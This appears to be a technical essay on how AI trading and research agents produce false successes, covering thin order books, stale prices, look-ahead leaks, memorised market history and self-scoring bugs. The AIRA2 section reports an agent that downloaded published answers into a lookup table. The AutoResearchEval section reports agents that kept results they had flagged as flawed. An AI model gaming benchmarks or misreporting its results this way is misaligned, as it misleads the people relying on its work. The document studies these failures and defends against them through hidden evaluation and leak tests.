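An agent can also create the misleading price itself. Suppose sellers offer 100 contracts each at 50, 53, 57 and 60 cents, and buyers bid for 100 each at 48, 45 and 41 cents. The agent buys 300 contracts for $160. The lowest ask has now risen from 50 to 60 cents, only because the agent bought the cheaper contracts.

| Way of valuing the 300 contracts | Value | Profit |
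|---|---|---|
| Last trade, 57 cents | $171 | +$11 |
| Midpoint of 48 and 60 cents | $162 | +$2 |
| Best bid, 48 cents | $144 | −$16 |
| Selling all of them now | $134 | −$26 |

The two most common displays show the agent making a profit. If it takes the higher price as confirmation of its forecast, it may buy more, which raises the price again, and the displayed profit lasts until it tries to sell. Valuing the position at the best bid is much safer, but still overstates its value when the position is larger than the quantity bid at that price.

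In big stocks, traders split large orders into small pieces and spread them over hours. The usual estimate of how far such an order moves the price is the square-root rule:

I = c × σ × √(Q/V)

In the square-root law, I = cσ√(Q/V), I is the price move by the end of the order, as a fraction of the price, σ is the stock's daily volatility, Q is the size of the order, V is the normal daily volume and c is a constant. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) fits the law to 178 days of trading in Apple shares and estimates c at 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. The study had to reconstruct the orders because the data don't show which trades belonged to the same one. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks*, found support for the law across the whole Tokyo Stock Exchange. *The "double" square-root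 law* (2025), which also uses Tokyo data, presents evidence that the effect is mechanical, which would mean that an agent's order moves the price even when the agent has no information about the stock.

For a stock with a daily volatility of 2 percent and c = 0.69, an order for 1 percent of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.14 percent, or 14 basis points (hundredths of a percent). An order four times as large moves it twice as far. The agent pays about two-thirds of the final move on average, since its early purchases are cheaper. With an apparent edge of 20 basis points, it would break even on an order for 4.7 percent of daily volume and make its largest total profit on an order for 2.1 percent. With the lower value of c, both order sizes would be about four times as large. The calculation ignores the spread and the cost of selling the shares later.

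All three studies concern stocks. In a prediction market with only a few offers, adding up the offers, as in the table, is more reliable than using a formula.

### What a simulator lets through

Most of these artifacts turn into recorded profit only if the simulator's fill rule lets the agent trade on them. A rule that fills orders at the midpoint saves the agent the whole spread on every round trip. On a contract with a 4-cent spread, an agent that trades at random breaks even in the simulator but loses 4 cents per round trip in the market. A rule that fills any quantity at the best quote ignores how much is available at that price.

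Even when prices are live, an agent may not be able to trade at them. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) ran 21 language models for 50 days on streaming data, so the models couldn't see the future. Each model states what share of its money it wants in each asset, and the software moves the money at the observed price, with no trading costs. Yu and colleagues justify leaving out the models' effect on prices by choosing heavily traded assets. That is reasonable for Nvidia shares, but less so for the ten Polymarket contracts, where a bid-ask spread of a few cents can be a large part of the price.

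Resting orders, which an agent leaves in the order book, are harder to simulate. Suppose the price touches the agent's bid of 48 cents ten times. Seven times it bounces back to 50, and three times it falls through to 45. A simulator that fills the bid at every touch records seven gains of 2 cents and three losses of 3, for a profit of 5 cents. But other bids at 48 may be ahead of the agent's in the queue. When the price bounces, those bids often take everything sold at 48, and when it falls through, every bid at 48 gets filled. If the agent gets only one of the seven good fills and all three bad ones, it loses 7 cents.

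*PredictionMarketBench* deals with this by placing each resting order behind the contracts already displayed. It replays recorded order books and trades from four Kalshi events in January 2026 (a Bitcoin price, New York's high temperature and two football markets) and charges fees on every fill. At a price of 50 cents, the fee per contract is 1.75 cents for an immediate order and 0.44 cents for a resting order. Each agent started each event with $1,000 and could act every five minutes.

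An agent running on GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, lost $110.62 over the four events, while a program that traded at random lost $5.13. The agent traded 2,077 contracts and the random trader 83, so the agent lost slightly less per contract, 5.3 cents against 6.2. By the fee formula, fees can explain at most about $36 of the agent's loss. Most of the rest must have come from the spread and from backing the wrong side, and large losses at settlement are prominent in the benchmark's own account.

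The third agent made $66.68 using an old rule called Bollinger Bands, which buys when a price drops unusually far below its recent average and sells when it rises far above. The rule is a bet on reversals, but it uses midpoints, so bid-ask bounce can't explain the profit. However, $64.10 of the profit came from the Bitcoin event. The rule also relied mainly on resting orders, so the result depends on how well the simulated queue matches a real one. The simulator also leaves out delays and other traders' reactions.

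Fees can't always be deducted after a simulation ends. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026) points out that when an account is short of cash, paying fees changes which later orders it can afford. In one set of simulated runs on Polymarket, a fee of 100 basis points made the median return negative, but a few large gains kept the average positive.

### PolyBench and the size of the bet

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) tested how much order-book depth matters. The dataset covers 38,666 Polymarket markets, collected between February 6 and 12, 2026, with news and, for about half of them, the order book. Seven language models each made about 5,100 predictions on markets that had since been decided. For each purchase, the simulator set the amount to spend by multiplying a base stake by the model's stated confidence. It then bought the cheapest contracts on offer until it had spent that amount, and held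 them to settlement.

At a base stake of $10, MiMo-V2-Flash returned 17.6 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 6.2 percent, while the other five models lost between 9.2 and 25.2 percent. Cheng and colleagues then raised the stake for the two profitable models. Returns held until about $100, then shrank sharply as the stake rose to $1,000 and purchases used up the cheap offers. MiMo's returns lasted longer, to about $500. The forecasts were identical at every stake, so the decline came entirely from execution.

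The test still favors the models in some ways. It fills every order from the same snapshot the model read, as if the model responded instantly, and subtracts no fees from the profit. It also records only the five best price levels. If those run out, the simulator invests less than the model requested and calculates the return on the smaller amount, so a model that tries to spend $1,000 but finds only $80 worth of contracts is scored on its return on $80. MiMo's profit also depends on a few long shots that returned over 1,000 percent each.

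The seven models labelled some of their purchases "arbitrage", and six of them lost money on those purchases. DeepSeek-V3.2 used the label most, on 15.3 percent of its trades, and lost 35.4 percent on them. A complete arbitrage can't lose at settlement, so most of these purchases were something else, though *PolyBench* doesn't establish what. The models may have misread the rules or bought only part of a set. The simulator also scaled each purchase by confidence, so even a correct set could have ended up with unequal positions.

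### Prediction Arena

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six of the strongest language models then available $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi. The models traded from January 12 to March 9, 2026, and all six lost money. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own positions, could search the web, and could place orders for immediate execution. The accounts valued positions at the bid, so the cost of the spread showed up immediately.

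| Model | Trades | Return over 57 days | Settled positions that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 checkpoint | 424 | −20.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 15.4% |

The same models also traded with real money on Polymarket from February 9 and lost only 1.1 percent on average. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an average return of −22.6 percent on Kalshi over the same four weeks, but that figure doesn't fit their own results, in which the full 57-day returns average −24.0 percent and more than half of that loss had already happened by February 14. The models made only 481 trades on Polymarket, compared with 2,916 on Kalshi, and one of them made none. They also chose their own markets on Polymarket but had a fixed list on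 Kalshi, so the gap is weak evidence of which exchange has the more trustworthy prices.

Four newer models traded with simulated money from March 6 to 9. Their Kalshi returns, from −4.09 to +1.22 percent, look far better than the first group's. But the simulator executed every order, whether or not anyone was there to take the other side, while the exchange frequently rejected the first group's live orders because no contracts were available at their price. The orders most likely to be rejected are those placed when the displayed price is too good to be true, and these add the most false profit in a simulation. The groups also used different models and traded for different periods, three days for the simulated group and 57 for the live one. The simulated group's best Kalshi result came from five trades. Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups.

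Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the losses to bad weather forecasts, since 71 to 97 percent of each model's settled positions were in weather markets. The losses alone therefore don't show that stale or thin prices were to blame. Win rates don't identify the cause either, because a contract bought at 20 cents makes money on average if it wins 31 percent of the time. GLM-4.7 had the best return with the third-lowest win rate. Spreads of 2 to 5 cents were common, and the models based their decisions on prices fetched at the start of each cycle, so execution must have cost something. Separating that cost from the effect of bad forecasting would require the quotes at each decision and each order, as well as the price paid.

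### Four minutes to decide

Prices also go stale while language-model agents decide. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 academic trading agents. All 15 have to wait for a language model and outside data before acting, and 10 also have to wait for several agents to exchange messages. Wang and Saxena timed only one, the widely used TradingAgents, which took a median of more than 240 seconds to reach a decision over five runs in its fastest configuration.

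For a stock with a daily volatility of 2 percent, the price typically moves about 20 basis points in four minutes. These moves tend to hurt an agent that trades on news rather than average out, because faster traders have read the same news and already pushed the price in the direction the agent was about to bet on. A four-minute delay barely affects a strategy that holds shares for months, but a stop-loss, a rule that sells once a price has fallen by a set amount, can fail badly.

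### August 24, 2015

Shares of an exchange-traded fund (ETF) trade all day like stocks. Their price normally stays close to the value of the fund's holdings, because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. On the morning of August 24, 2015, US share prices plunged, and for several minutes comparisons between ETF prices and the value of their holdings were wrong.

SPY, the largest ETF that tracks the S&P 500 index, was 7.8 percent below Friday's close by 9:35, according to the SEC's research note on the episode, whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. At live prices from all exchanges, SPY's holdings fell by as much as 8 percent, slightly more than SPY itself. But the published index never fell more than 5.2 percent that day, which made SPY look at least 2.6 percentage points too cheap. The index took each stock's price from its home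 exchange, and at 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies. For the others, the index was still using Friday's closing prices. An agent that bought SPY and tried to sell the stocks at their index prices would have found no buyers.

At least one automatic system relied on the wrong number. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent. SPY's holdings had fallen by more than 7 percent, but trading continued because the rule uses the published index.

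Other ETFs really did become too cheap. According to the SEC's note, the quantity on offer near the best prices was more than 90 percent below normal for exchange-traded products in the opening minutes, just as selling surged. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), an SEC study, reports that 302 of 1,569 ETFs had price moves violent enough to trigger a trading pause. The funds with the largest drops in liquidity were five times as likely to pause as those with the smallest.

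Stop-loss orders made things worse for their owners, because once triggered they usually sell to the highest bidder, however low the bid. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes an adviser whose orders to sell after a 15 percent fall sold 30 percent down. By midday most prices had returned to about their pre-opening levels.

Outdated index prices can't explain all of this. InvestmentNews notes that QQQ, the Nasdaq-100 fund, also swung wildly, even though every Nasdaq-listed stock opened on time. So a fund trading far below its index that morning could have been a false bargain, because the index was out of date, or a real one, because the fund had run out of buyers. An agent comparing only the two displayed prices could not have told which.

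## Data and scoring errors that look like success

An agent that tries to trade at a price that is no longer available soon finds out, because nobody fills the order. An error in the test data or scoring code can last much longer, because every new test repeats it and records another success, with no failed order to reveal the problem.

### News matched to the wrong price

Look-ahead often comes from matching data by date, as when a dataset pairs a 16:05 headline with that day's 16:00 closing price. Suppose the headline reports unexpectedly high profits, and the shares close at $100, then open at $103 the next morning and stay there all day. A backtest shows a 3 percent gain because it assumes a purchase at the close, before the headline was published, while a trader who buys at the next open pays $103 and earns nothing.

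Wang measured the size of this error on US stocks in 2026 with a simple trading rule. The rule is to buy a stock for one day after a headline about better-than-expected results or a raised outlook, and to short it after a headline about worse-than-expected results or a lowered outlook.

| Average profit per trade | Matched by date, traded from close to close | Shown at publication time, traded from the next open |
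|---|---|---|
| All trades | +32.0 basis points (444 trades) | −6.7 basis points (458 trades) |
| Trades on the 178 headlines published after the close | +103.0 basis points | −8.3 basis points |

The after-close headlines account for more than the whole profit in the first column. If each of them led to one trade, the other 266 trades, which used news available in time, lost about 15 basis points each. So the rule made money only on headlines that had not yet been published at the time of the trade.

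Wang's benchmark for trading agents, rta-bench-1, aims to exclude this error. It replays three periods of the US market: a rally from January to November 2026, the bear market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. An agent can hold up to ten of 56 large stocks. After every fifth market close, it receives prices, indicators, its own positions and recent headlines, and its orders fill at the next day's open. The software shows a headline only if it came out before the close. If a timestamp is unclear, the software assumes the later time, so a headline with a date but no time counts as published at the end of that day. The agent may therefore get some news late, which is much more likely to hide a real edge than to create a false one.

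The two columns of the table differ in both the news available and the price paid. Wang separated the two effects in 18 further runs, in which two models saw every headline from the decision day, including those published in the evening, but still bought at the next open. Their returns were 1.4 percentage points lower than in matched runs without the evening news, with a 95 percent interval from −4.4 to +1.9, so the early news brought no measurable gain. Over the next five days, their trades in stocks with evening headlines matched SPY, the S&P 500 fund, when measured from the open, and beat it by 0.53 percent when measured from the earlier close. The 0.53 percent figure is uncertain, with a t-statistic (the average divided by its standard error) of 1.5 when the usual threshold is 2, but like the example, it suggests that early news is worth little unless the simulator also fills the order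 at the old price.

The leak still affected the agents' risk. With the evening headlines, their worst five-day loss was 1.1 percentage points larger on average, and it was larger in 17 of the 18 pairs of runs.

The false signals also look sensible. Wang had a language model sort headlines into 11 types, such as earnings and analyst ratings, and mark each headline as good or bad for the stock, which makes 22 groups. When headlines were matched by date, five groups seemed to predict the next day's return. For example, stocks with bad earnings news fell 0.79 percent relative to SPY, with a t-statistic of 3.0. When headlines were matched by publication time instead, no group reached a t-statistic of 2, and the fall after bad earnings news was 0.08 percent. Companies published 39 percent of the earnings headlines after the close, compared with 1 percent of the analyst-rating headlines. The leak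 therefore most inflated the apparent effect of earnings news, which an experienced investor would expect to matter.

Wang compared the two methods for good and bad news about earnings and company outlooks in each of the three periods, and matching by date gave the higher return in all 12 cases. More data would not have exposed an error this consistent, because it becomes more statistically significant as the sample grows.

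### A model that remembers the test

Correct timestamps don't help if a language model's training text describes what happened next. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, whose training text ends in February 2026, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. It got the direction right 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after February 2026, the correlation fell to 0.25. The 95 percent intervals for the two correlations (0.51 to 0.80 and −0.05 to 0.55) overlap slightly, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

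Other models remembered 2022 less well. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for the small model Llama 3.2 3B. A backtest on 2022 could therefore rank these models partly by how well they remember that year, which doesn't help them trade in a live market.

To limit this, rta-bench-1 also runs each period "blind". The software replaces company names with codes and dates with day numbers, sets every stock's first price to 100, and masks well-known people and products in the headlines. Wang compared 43 blind runs with matching runs that used the real names. The named runs returned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mostly because the agents held more stock. Luna's forecasts from data were no better with the real names.

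So Luna could recall 2022 when asked, but this didn't visibly help it trade. That is reassuring for this benchmark and prompt, but Wang warns that an agent asked other questions might behave differently. Testing only on dates after Luna's cutoff avoids the problem, but leaves only roughly nine months of the benchmark's data.

### Companies chosen with hindsight

The list of stocks can also leak information about the future. The 56 companies in rta-bench-1 are among the largest in the United States today, and nobody choosing stocks in January 2020 could have known which companies those would be. An equal investment in all 56 returned 40.1 percent in 2020, compared with 17.2 percent for SPY. This is survivorship bias, because the list leaves out companies that looked just as strong in 2020 and then shrank or disappeared.

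The same list beat SPY by 6.2 percentage points in 2022 and trailed it by 0.7 points in 2026. Hindsight would likely produce this pattern, because the list leaks less future information when the test period is closer to the date the list was made. But three periods are too few to prove that hindsight is the cause. Equal weights also give smaller companies more influence than they have in SPY, which can help or hurt in any given year.

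An agent picking stocks at random from this list in 2020 would have had a good chance of beating the index and looking skilled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned 25.4 percent that year in a blind run, well above SPY but well below the list's own return. Comparing each agent's return with the list's as well as the index's makes the bias visible. A better fix is to use a list drawn up at the start of each period, which would include the companies that later failed.

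### Replaying decisions with a random future

Any line of code that helps build a prompt can introduce look-ahead, and a person reading the code may miss it, so rta-bench-1 includes an automatic test. The software picks a cut day and replaces every later price and headline with a random one. It then replays the agent's recorded orders and rebuilds the prompts. Every prompt up to the cut day has to match the original exactly. If one doesn't, information from the future has leaked into it. The test costs little to run because it needs no new calls to the language model.

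Wang tried the test on four planted leaks, each in 12 recorded runs. The original version used three cut days, placed 30, 55 and 80 percent of the way through each period. A second version moved each cut to the nearest day when the agent made a decision.

| Planted leak | Caught with fixed cut days | Caught with cuts on decision days |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines matched by date | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
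| The next day's return added to the prompt | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Headline times read four hours early | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| One headline in twenty dated three days early | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

All 12 misses were in the 2026 period, because none of the three fixed cuts in that period fell on a day when the agents made their weekly decisions. Suppose an agent decides after the close on days 65 and 70, and a leak shows it that evening's headlines each time. If the cut falls on day 65, the software randomizes that evening's headlines, the prompt changes and the test catches the leak. If the cut falls on day 67, the day 65 headlines are older than the cut, so the software doesn't change them and the day 65 prompt stays the same. The day 70 prompt changes, but the test ignores it because it comes after the cut.

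With the cuts on decision days, the test caught all 48 planted leaks. Neither version raised a false alarm on the unaltered software. The same idea would expose the strategy that Gençay planted, which used the next day's return and got a perfect deflated Sharpe ratio. Randomizing the next day's prices would change the trades that strategy makes today.

The test covers only what the replay puts into the prompt. It can't detect a model's memory of 2022, which isn't in the prompt, or a list of only surviving companies, which is the same in every random version. It would probably also miss a headline that the news supplier dated too early, because the software would treat it as old news and leave it unchanged.

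### A perfect score from mismatched labels

Research agents often write the code that scores their own work, so a bug in that code can look like a discovery. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such bug from a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Contestants had to predict which of two chatbots a person would prefer, or whether they would call a tie.

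The contest scores models by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better. A model that gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third scores ln 3, or about 1.10. To score zero, a model would have to give a probability of 1 to every person's actual choice.

The agent's solution reported a log loss of exactly 0.0. Its code had converted the true outcomes into labels, which a comment in the code shows the agent expected to be the numbers 0, 1 and 2, but they were column names such as "winner_model_b". The code then called a scoring function from scikit-learn, a widely used software library, and specified 0, 1 and 2 as the possible labels. None of the true outcomes matched those numbers, but the function returned 0.0 instead of raising an error, and it would have done so for any predictions. This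 is probably because log loss adds a term only for the outcome marked as correct, and no outcome was marked.

The search ranked this solution first, although the model behind it was unremarkable. Since log loss can't fall below zero, no later solution could beat it.

A false top score also affects what a search tries next. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' own research agent, AIRA2, improves its solutions by evolution. It repeatedly picks an earlier solution as a parent and has a language model modify it. With N solutions, the chance of picking the one ranked r is proportional to

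(N − r + 1)^(1/T)

where T controls how strongly the search favors its leaders. In the main experiments T is 0.2, so with ten solutions the leader becomes the parent about 45 percent of the time. If a search like this relied on scores that the solutions computed for themselves, nearly half of its new attempts would start from the broken one. Any that kept its scoring code would score 0.0 as well.

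Ranking solutions also discards the best warning sign, an implausibly good score. A log loss of 0.0 on a question of human taste is as suspicious as a two-digit Sharpe ratio, but a rank shows only that the solution came first.

### Hiding the score from the agent

AIRA2 avoids this by not letting agents score their own solutions. Before the search begins, its software splits the labeled data into three fixed parts. The agents train their models on 80 percent. Separate software scores every solution on another 10 percent and shows the agents only the score, never the answers. The last 10 percent serves only to choose the final submission. Hambardzumyan and colleagues call this method Hidden Consistent Evaluation.

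Researchers compared AIRA2 on 30 Kaggle competitions with a version whose agents chose their own test data and reported their own scores. The figures below are average percentile ranks on the competitions' real test data, where 100 means first place among the human entries.

| Search time | Hidden evaluation | Self-reported scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
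| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives somewhat smaller gains, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. The averages have standard errors of about 4 points, so the gain is large by either set of figures. With self-reported scores, two extra days of computing on eight processors brought no improvement.

Earlier studies found that research agents stop improving or get worse as they search longer, and attributed this to overfitting to the data used to score solutions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested that explanation by choosing the final solution in two ways, once using the data that had guided the search and once using data that hadn't. If the agents were overfitting, the first method should have given worse results on the real test as the search went on. But results kept improving, and the two methods differed only slightly. The earlier decline therefore seems to have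 come mostly from noise in the scoring.

An agent that picks its highest-scoring solution could be picking one whose score is inflated by noise, an effect called the optimizer's curse. When agents score their own solutions, they may score each one on a different random sample of the data and with different code. Some solutions get an easy sample or a bug that raises their score, and a longer search finds more of them. Scoring every solution on the same data weakens the effect because the solutions then share much of the error.

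The experiment doesn't show which part of hidden evaluation matters most, because the comparison changed the data split, the scoring code and the agents' access to the answers at once. The small difference between the two ways of choosing suggests that the last 10 percent of the data contributed little.

The result also may not apply to trading. Gençay's agent tested all its strategies on the same years of data, and the best one did badly afterwards. Real edges in market data are tiny compared with the noise, whereas a better model usually scores better in a Kaggle contest. Hambardzumyan and colleagues themselves expect that overfitting could become a problem for research agents with more computing power.

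### Hidden answers that were public elsewhere

Even if the test software hides the answers, an agent may be able to find them on the internet. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning research tasks, and it beat the best recorded result on 11. When they read the code of those 11 solutions, they found that five had problems that didn't show up in the scores.

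The worst case involved a set of questions about company finances. The agent downloaded the published answers and built a lookup table, which is closer to deliberate gaming than to an honest mistake. Other cases were less clear. On a programming task, the agent used an existing coding model whose training data probably included the test problems or very similar ones. An agent can make this error without intending to cheat, because it tries several models and keeps the one that scores best. A contaminated model's score is inflated, like that of a trading model tested on 2022 after training on data from that year, and the model will do worse on new problems.

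The size of the improvement wouldn't have separated the clean results from the rest, and the lookup table's perfect score was a better clue. The table raised accuracy from 0.78 to 1.0, a gain of 28 percent, while the six clean solutions improved on the previous best by 6 to 29 percent.

### Eight hundred research runs

These cases show how false successes can arise, but not how often they do. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger sample, AutoResearchEval, in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They wrote 100 tasks based on published research, mostly scientific papers, and gave each one to eight agents built on different language models, for 800 runs. Each agent had to plan a study, search the literature, run experiments, analyze the results, write a report and review its own work. In 70 of the tasks, the agent had no score to track its progress.

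Human experts read some of the runs and sorted the failures they found into 45 patterns. An AI judge then checked the logs, code, data and report of every run for these patterns. Five of the patterns relate most directly to false success.

| Pattern | What the agent does | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected self-awareness | Finds a severe flaw in its own work and doesn't fix it | 660 (82.5%) |
| Circular validation | Tests a model on its own synthetic output, or relies on an unintended shortcut | 552 (69.0%) |
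| Artifacts as insights | Takes a bug, a code anomaly or noise for a breakthrough | 419 (52.4%) |
| Right for the wrong reason | Hits the target through a hidden bug, a leak or luck | 350 (43.8%) |
| Skeptic-Deficit | Accepts results without questioning them | 315 (39.4%) |

The full definition of Skeptic-Deficit is "Uncritically accepting tool outputs, intermediate code results, and environmental feedback." The judge found a qualified form of it in another 201 runs.

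In a study of battery wear, a unit error by the agent made the battery's voltage appear ten times less sensitive to material loss from the negative electrode than it was. The agent's simulation showed the voltage changing by only 0.049 millivolts for each percent of material lost, so the agent calculated that a voltage test could detect the loss only once it reached 122 percent. An electrode can't lose more than 100 percent of its material, but the agent reported that the loss was practically undetectable and called this a critical finding that contradicted a published method. Correcting the error lowers the detection limit to about 12 percent, so the finding no longer holds.

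In another run, the agent already had the temperatures at which four related compounds decompose. It fitted a model with six adjustable parameters to those four temperatures, reproduced them to within about a tenth of a degree and claimed to have found the mechanism. With more parameters than measurements, a close fit is almost guaranteed and is not evidence that the mechanism is right. This is look-ahead in a laboratory setting, because the model was fitted to the same temperatures it was supposed to predict. An automatic grader nevertheless gave the run 0.9 for how well its conclusion matched the original paper.

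A faulty comparison can also produce a false success. One agent reported that its simple model for forecasting a building's energy load had 22.4 percent less error than a neural network. But the neural network had learned so little that it explained less than 8 percent of the variation in the data. The agent noticed this when it reviewed its own report and called the headline result "uninterpretable". It still left the 22.4 percent figure in the opening of the abstract. As the first row of the table suggests, agents often doubt a result without changing what they report.

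The reliability of these counts depends on the judge. Fei and colleagues compared it with human experts on 50 runs, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 for the individual patterns and 0.83 for the four broad causes that group them. Agreement among the experts was 0.85 after five rounds of refining the definitions. A language model that read only the transcript, without the code and data, scored 0.53 on the patterns, so access to the files seems to matter a great deal.

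Skeptic-Deficit has no separate agreement figure, and Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the group of patterns it belongs to, because identifying them requires judging the agent's reasoning. The experts had also refined the definitions on the same kind of sample they used to check the judge, which may have raised agreement above what it would be on new runs.

The judge's instructions may also have inflated the counts. They called for 25 to 40 separate problems per run, with fewer allowed for runs that failed early, and software sent back any analysis that listed too few. The judge recorded an average of 16 patterns per run. The 315 runs are therefore good evidence that uncritical acceptance is common among these agents, but 39.4 percent is only a rough estimate of how common.

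## Signals that agents follow although they predict nothing

An agent with accurate data and correct scoring code can still choose badly if it has learned to rely on a *spurious feature*, an input that was correlated with success in past data but neither causes success nor reliably predicts it. The agent will then expect a gain whenever the feature appears.

### Cows, grass and waterbirds

The best-known examples come from image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes neural networks that recognize cows well but fail when the cow is on a beach. Most cows in the training photos stand on grass, so the networks have learned to look for grass. Shortcut learning means learning a rule like this, which works on the training data and on new data of the same kind but fails when conditions change.

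A shortcut is harder to catch than overfitting. An overfitted rule fails on new data, so an ordinary held-out test exposes it. But a network that identifies cows by the grass around them passes that test, because the held-out cow photos contain as much grass as the training photos.

Networks that rely on such shortcuts can still learn the real feature, though some researchers concluded that they often fail to. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* using Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which 95 percent of the training birds appear on a matching background of land or water. On the hardest combination of bird and background, their network was right 73.8 percent of the time. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7 percent. It had learned to recognize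 the birds but gave the background too much weight in its final layer. Retraining only that layer, on a small set of pictures where bird and background were unrelated, fixed most of the problem. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reached 97 percent with a refined version of the method.

That repair works because every picture contains a bird, but a trading agent's prompt may contain nothing that predicts next week's return. In that case, changing the weights can't help.

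### Features that never predicted and features that stopped

Some market signals never predicted anything and were selected only because they fit past data by chance, while others predicted returns until conditions changed or too many people traded on them. It is often impossible to tell which is which from the past record alone. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) compares published trading signals with signals mined from 29,000 combinations of accounting numbers, where only those with a t-statistic above 2 or below -2 were kept. If all 29,000 were worthless, about 1,300 would pass that filter by chance. After the original sample period, the mined signals returned about as much as the published ones, so a peer-reviewed explanation seems to add little predictive value.

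New data helps distinguish a signal that never predicted anything from one that stopped predicting. The first fails as soon as it is tested outside the data searched to find it, while the second works on unsearched data for a while and then fades. Noise can hide the fading for years, though. Suppose a signal really earned 1 percent a month for eight years and then nothing for two, with a monthly standard deviation of 4 percent. Its ten-year average is 0.8 percent with a t-statistic of 2.2, which still looks good. The last two years average zero, but with a standard error of 0.8 points, so they can't rule out a continuing edge of 1 percent. Adding older data exposes a signal that never worked, but it makes a faded signal look better.

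### Ninety-one runs without alpha

rta-bench-1, the benchmark that replays three periods of the US market and shows headlines only after publication, also tested what trading agents gain from the signals they follow. Wang ran six models from four vendors through it, for 91 runs in total, and split each run's daily return above Treasury bills into parts:

return = α + b₁(market) + b₂(size) + b₃(growth) + b₄(momentum) + error

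Each factor is the return of a simple strategy. Growth, for example, is the Nasdaq-100's return minus the S&P 500's. The coefficients measure how much the agent's return moved with each factor, and alpha (α) is the average return that the factors don't explain. An agent that keeps half its money in an S&P 500 fund and half in Treasury bills has a market coefficient of 0.5 and an alpha of zero, however much it earns.

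No run had a significant alpha, but this alone is weak evidence against skill. The typical run's alpha had a standard error of 7.2 points a year, so only an alpha of about 14 percent would have been significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative: it was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to +0.1, which suggests little or no skill on average. In the median run, market and style exposure made up 78 percent of the return when its components are summed as absolute values.

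Low exposure to stocks also explains the agents' most impressive year, 2022. SPY lost 18.6 percent, while the six models' average returns in the blind runs ranged from −8.4 to +1.4 percent because they had only 44 percent of their money in stocks. In the 2026 rally, low exposure limited their gains, and no model averaged more than 8.1 percent while SPY gained 12.1. Their timing in 2020 was poor. They had 69 percent of their money in stocks at the February peak, 14 percent at the March low, and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

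Wang also checked the agents' 9,101 purchases and sales by replacing each stock with a random one from the same sector on the same day. Across 1,000 such replacements, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected by chance. The stocks they sold beat SPY by 0.32 percent over the next five trading days.

### Good news that came too late

The benchmark's software gives each stock a news score by rating its headlines with a list of positive and negative words. All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with high scores. An increase of one standard deviation in the score raised the chance of a purchase by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points, from a base of 3 percent. Yet the score's rank correlation with return relative to SPY over the next five days was 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero.

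The headlines did contain information. Wang measured price moves in 2026 for the ten stocks with the most news about earnings and company outlooks. The stock moved 0.92 percent relative to SPY in the direction of the news between the last price before such a headline and the next day's close. The move from the next market open, when the agents' orders filled, was 0.31 percent after costs, with a t-statistic of only 1.0. So the news score may describe well what has just happened to a stock, even though it doesn't predict what happens next.

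Wang removed the headlines to find out whether they mattered to the agents' results. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) took the same approach with image networks in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressing one feature at a time. A standard network kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed away about half of the texture, but only 28 percent when they scrambled local shapes. An older test, which used pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin, had suggested that networks rely mainly on texture. That test showed which feature a network prefers when two conflict, which isn't necessarily the one its performance depends on.

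Wang ran two models without headlines and again with each stock's news replaced by another stock's. The table compares these runs with matching normal runs.

| Change | Total return, in points (95% interval) | Five-day return per decision, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No headlines | −0.3 (−3.4 to +2.7) | +0.09 (−0.08 to +0.24) |
| Another stock's headlines | −2.2 (−5.3 to +1.1) | +0.15 (−0.05 to +0.38) |

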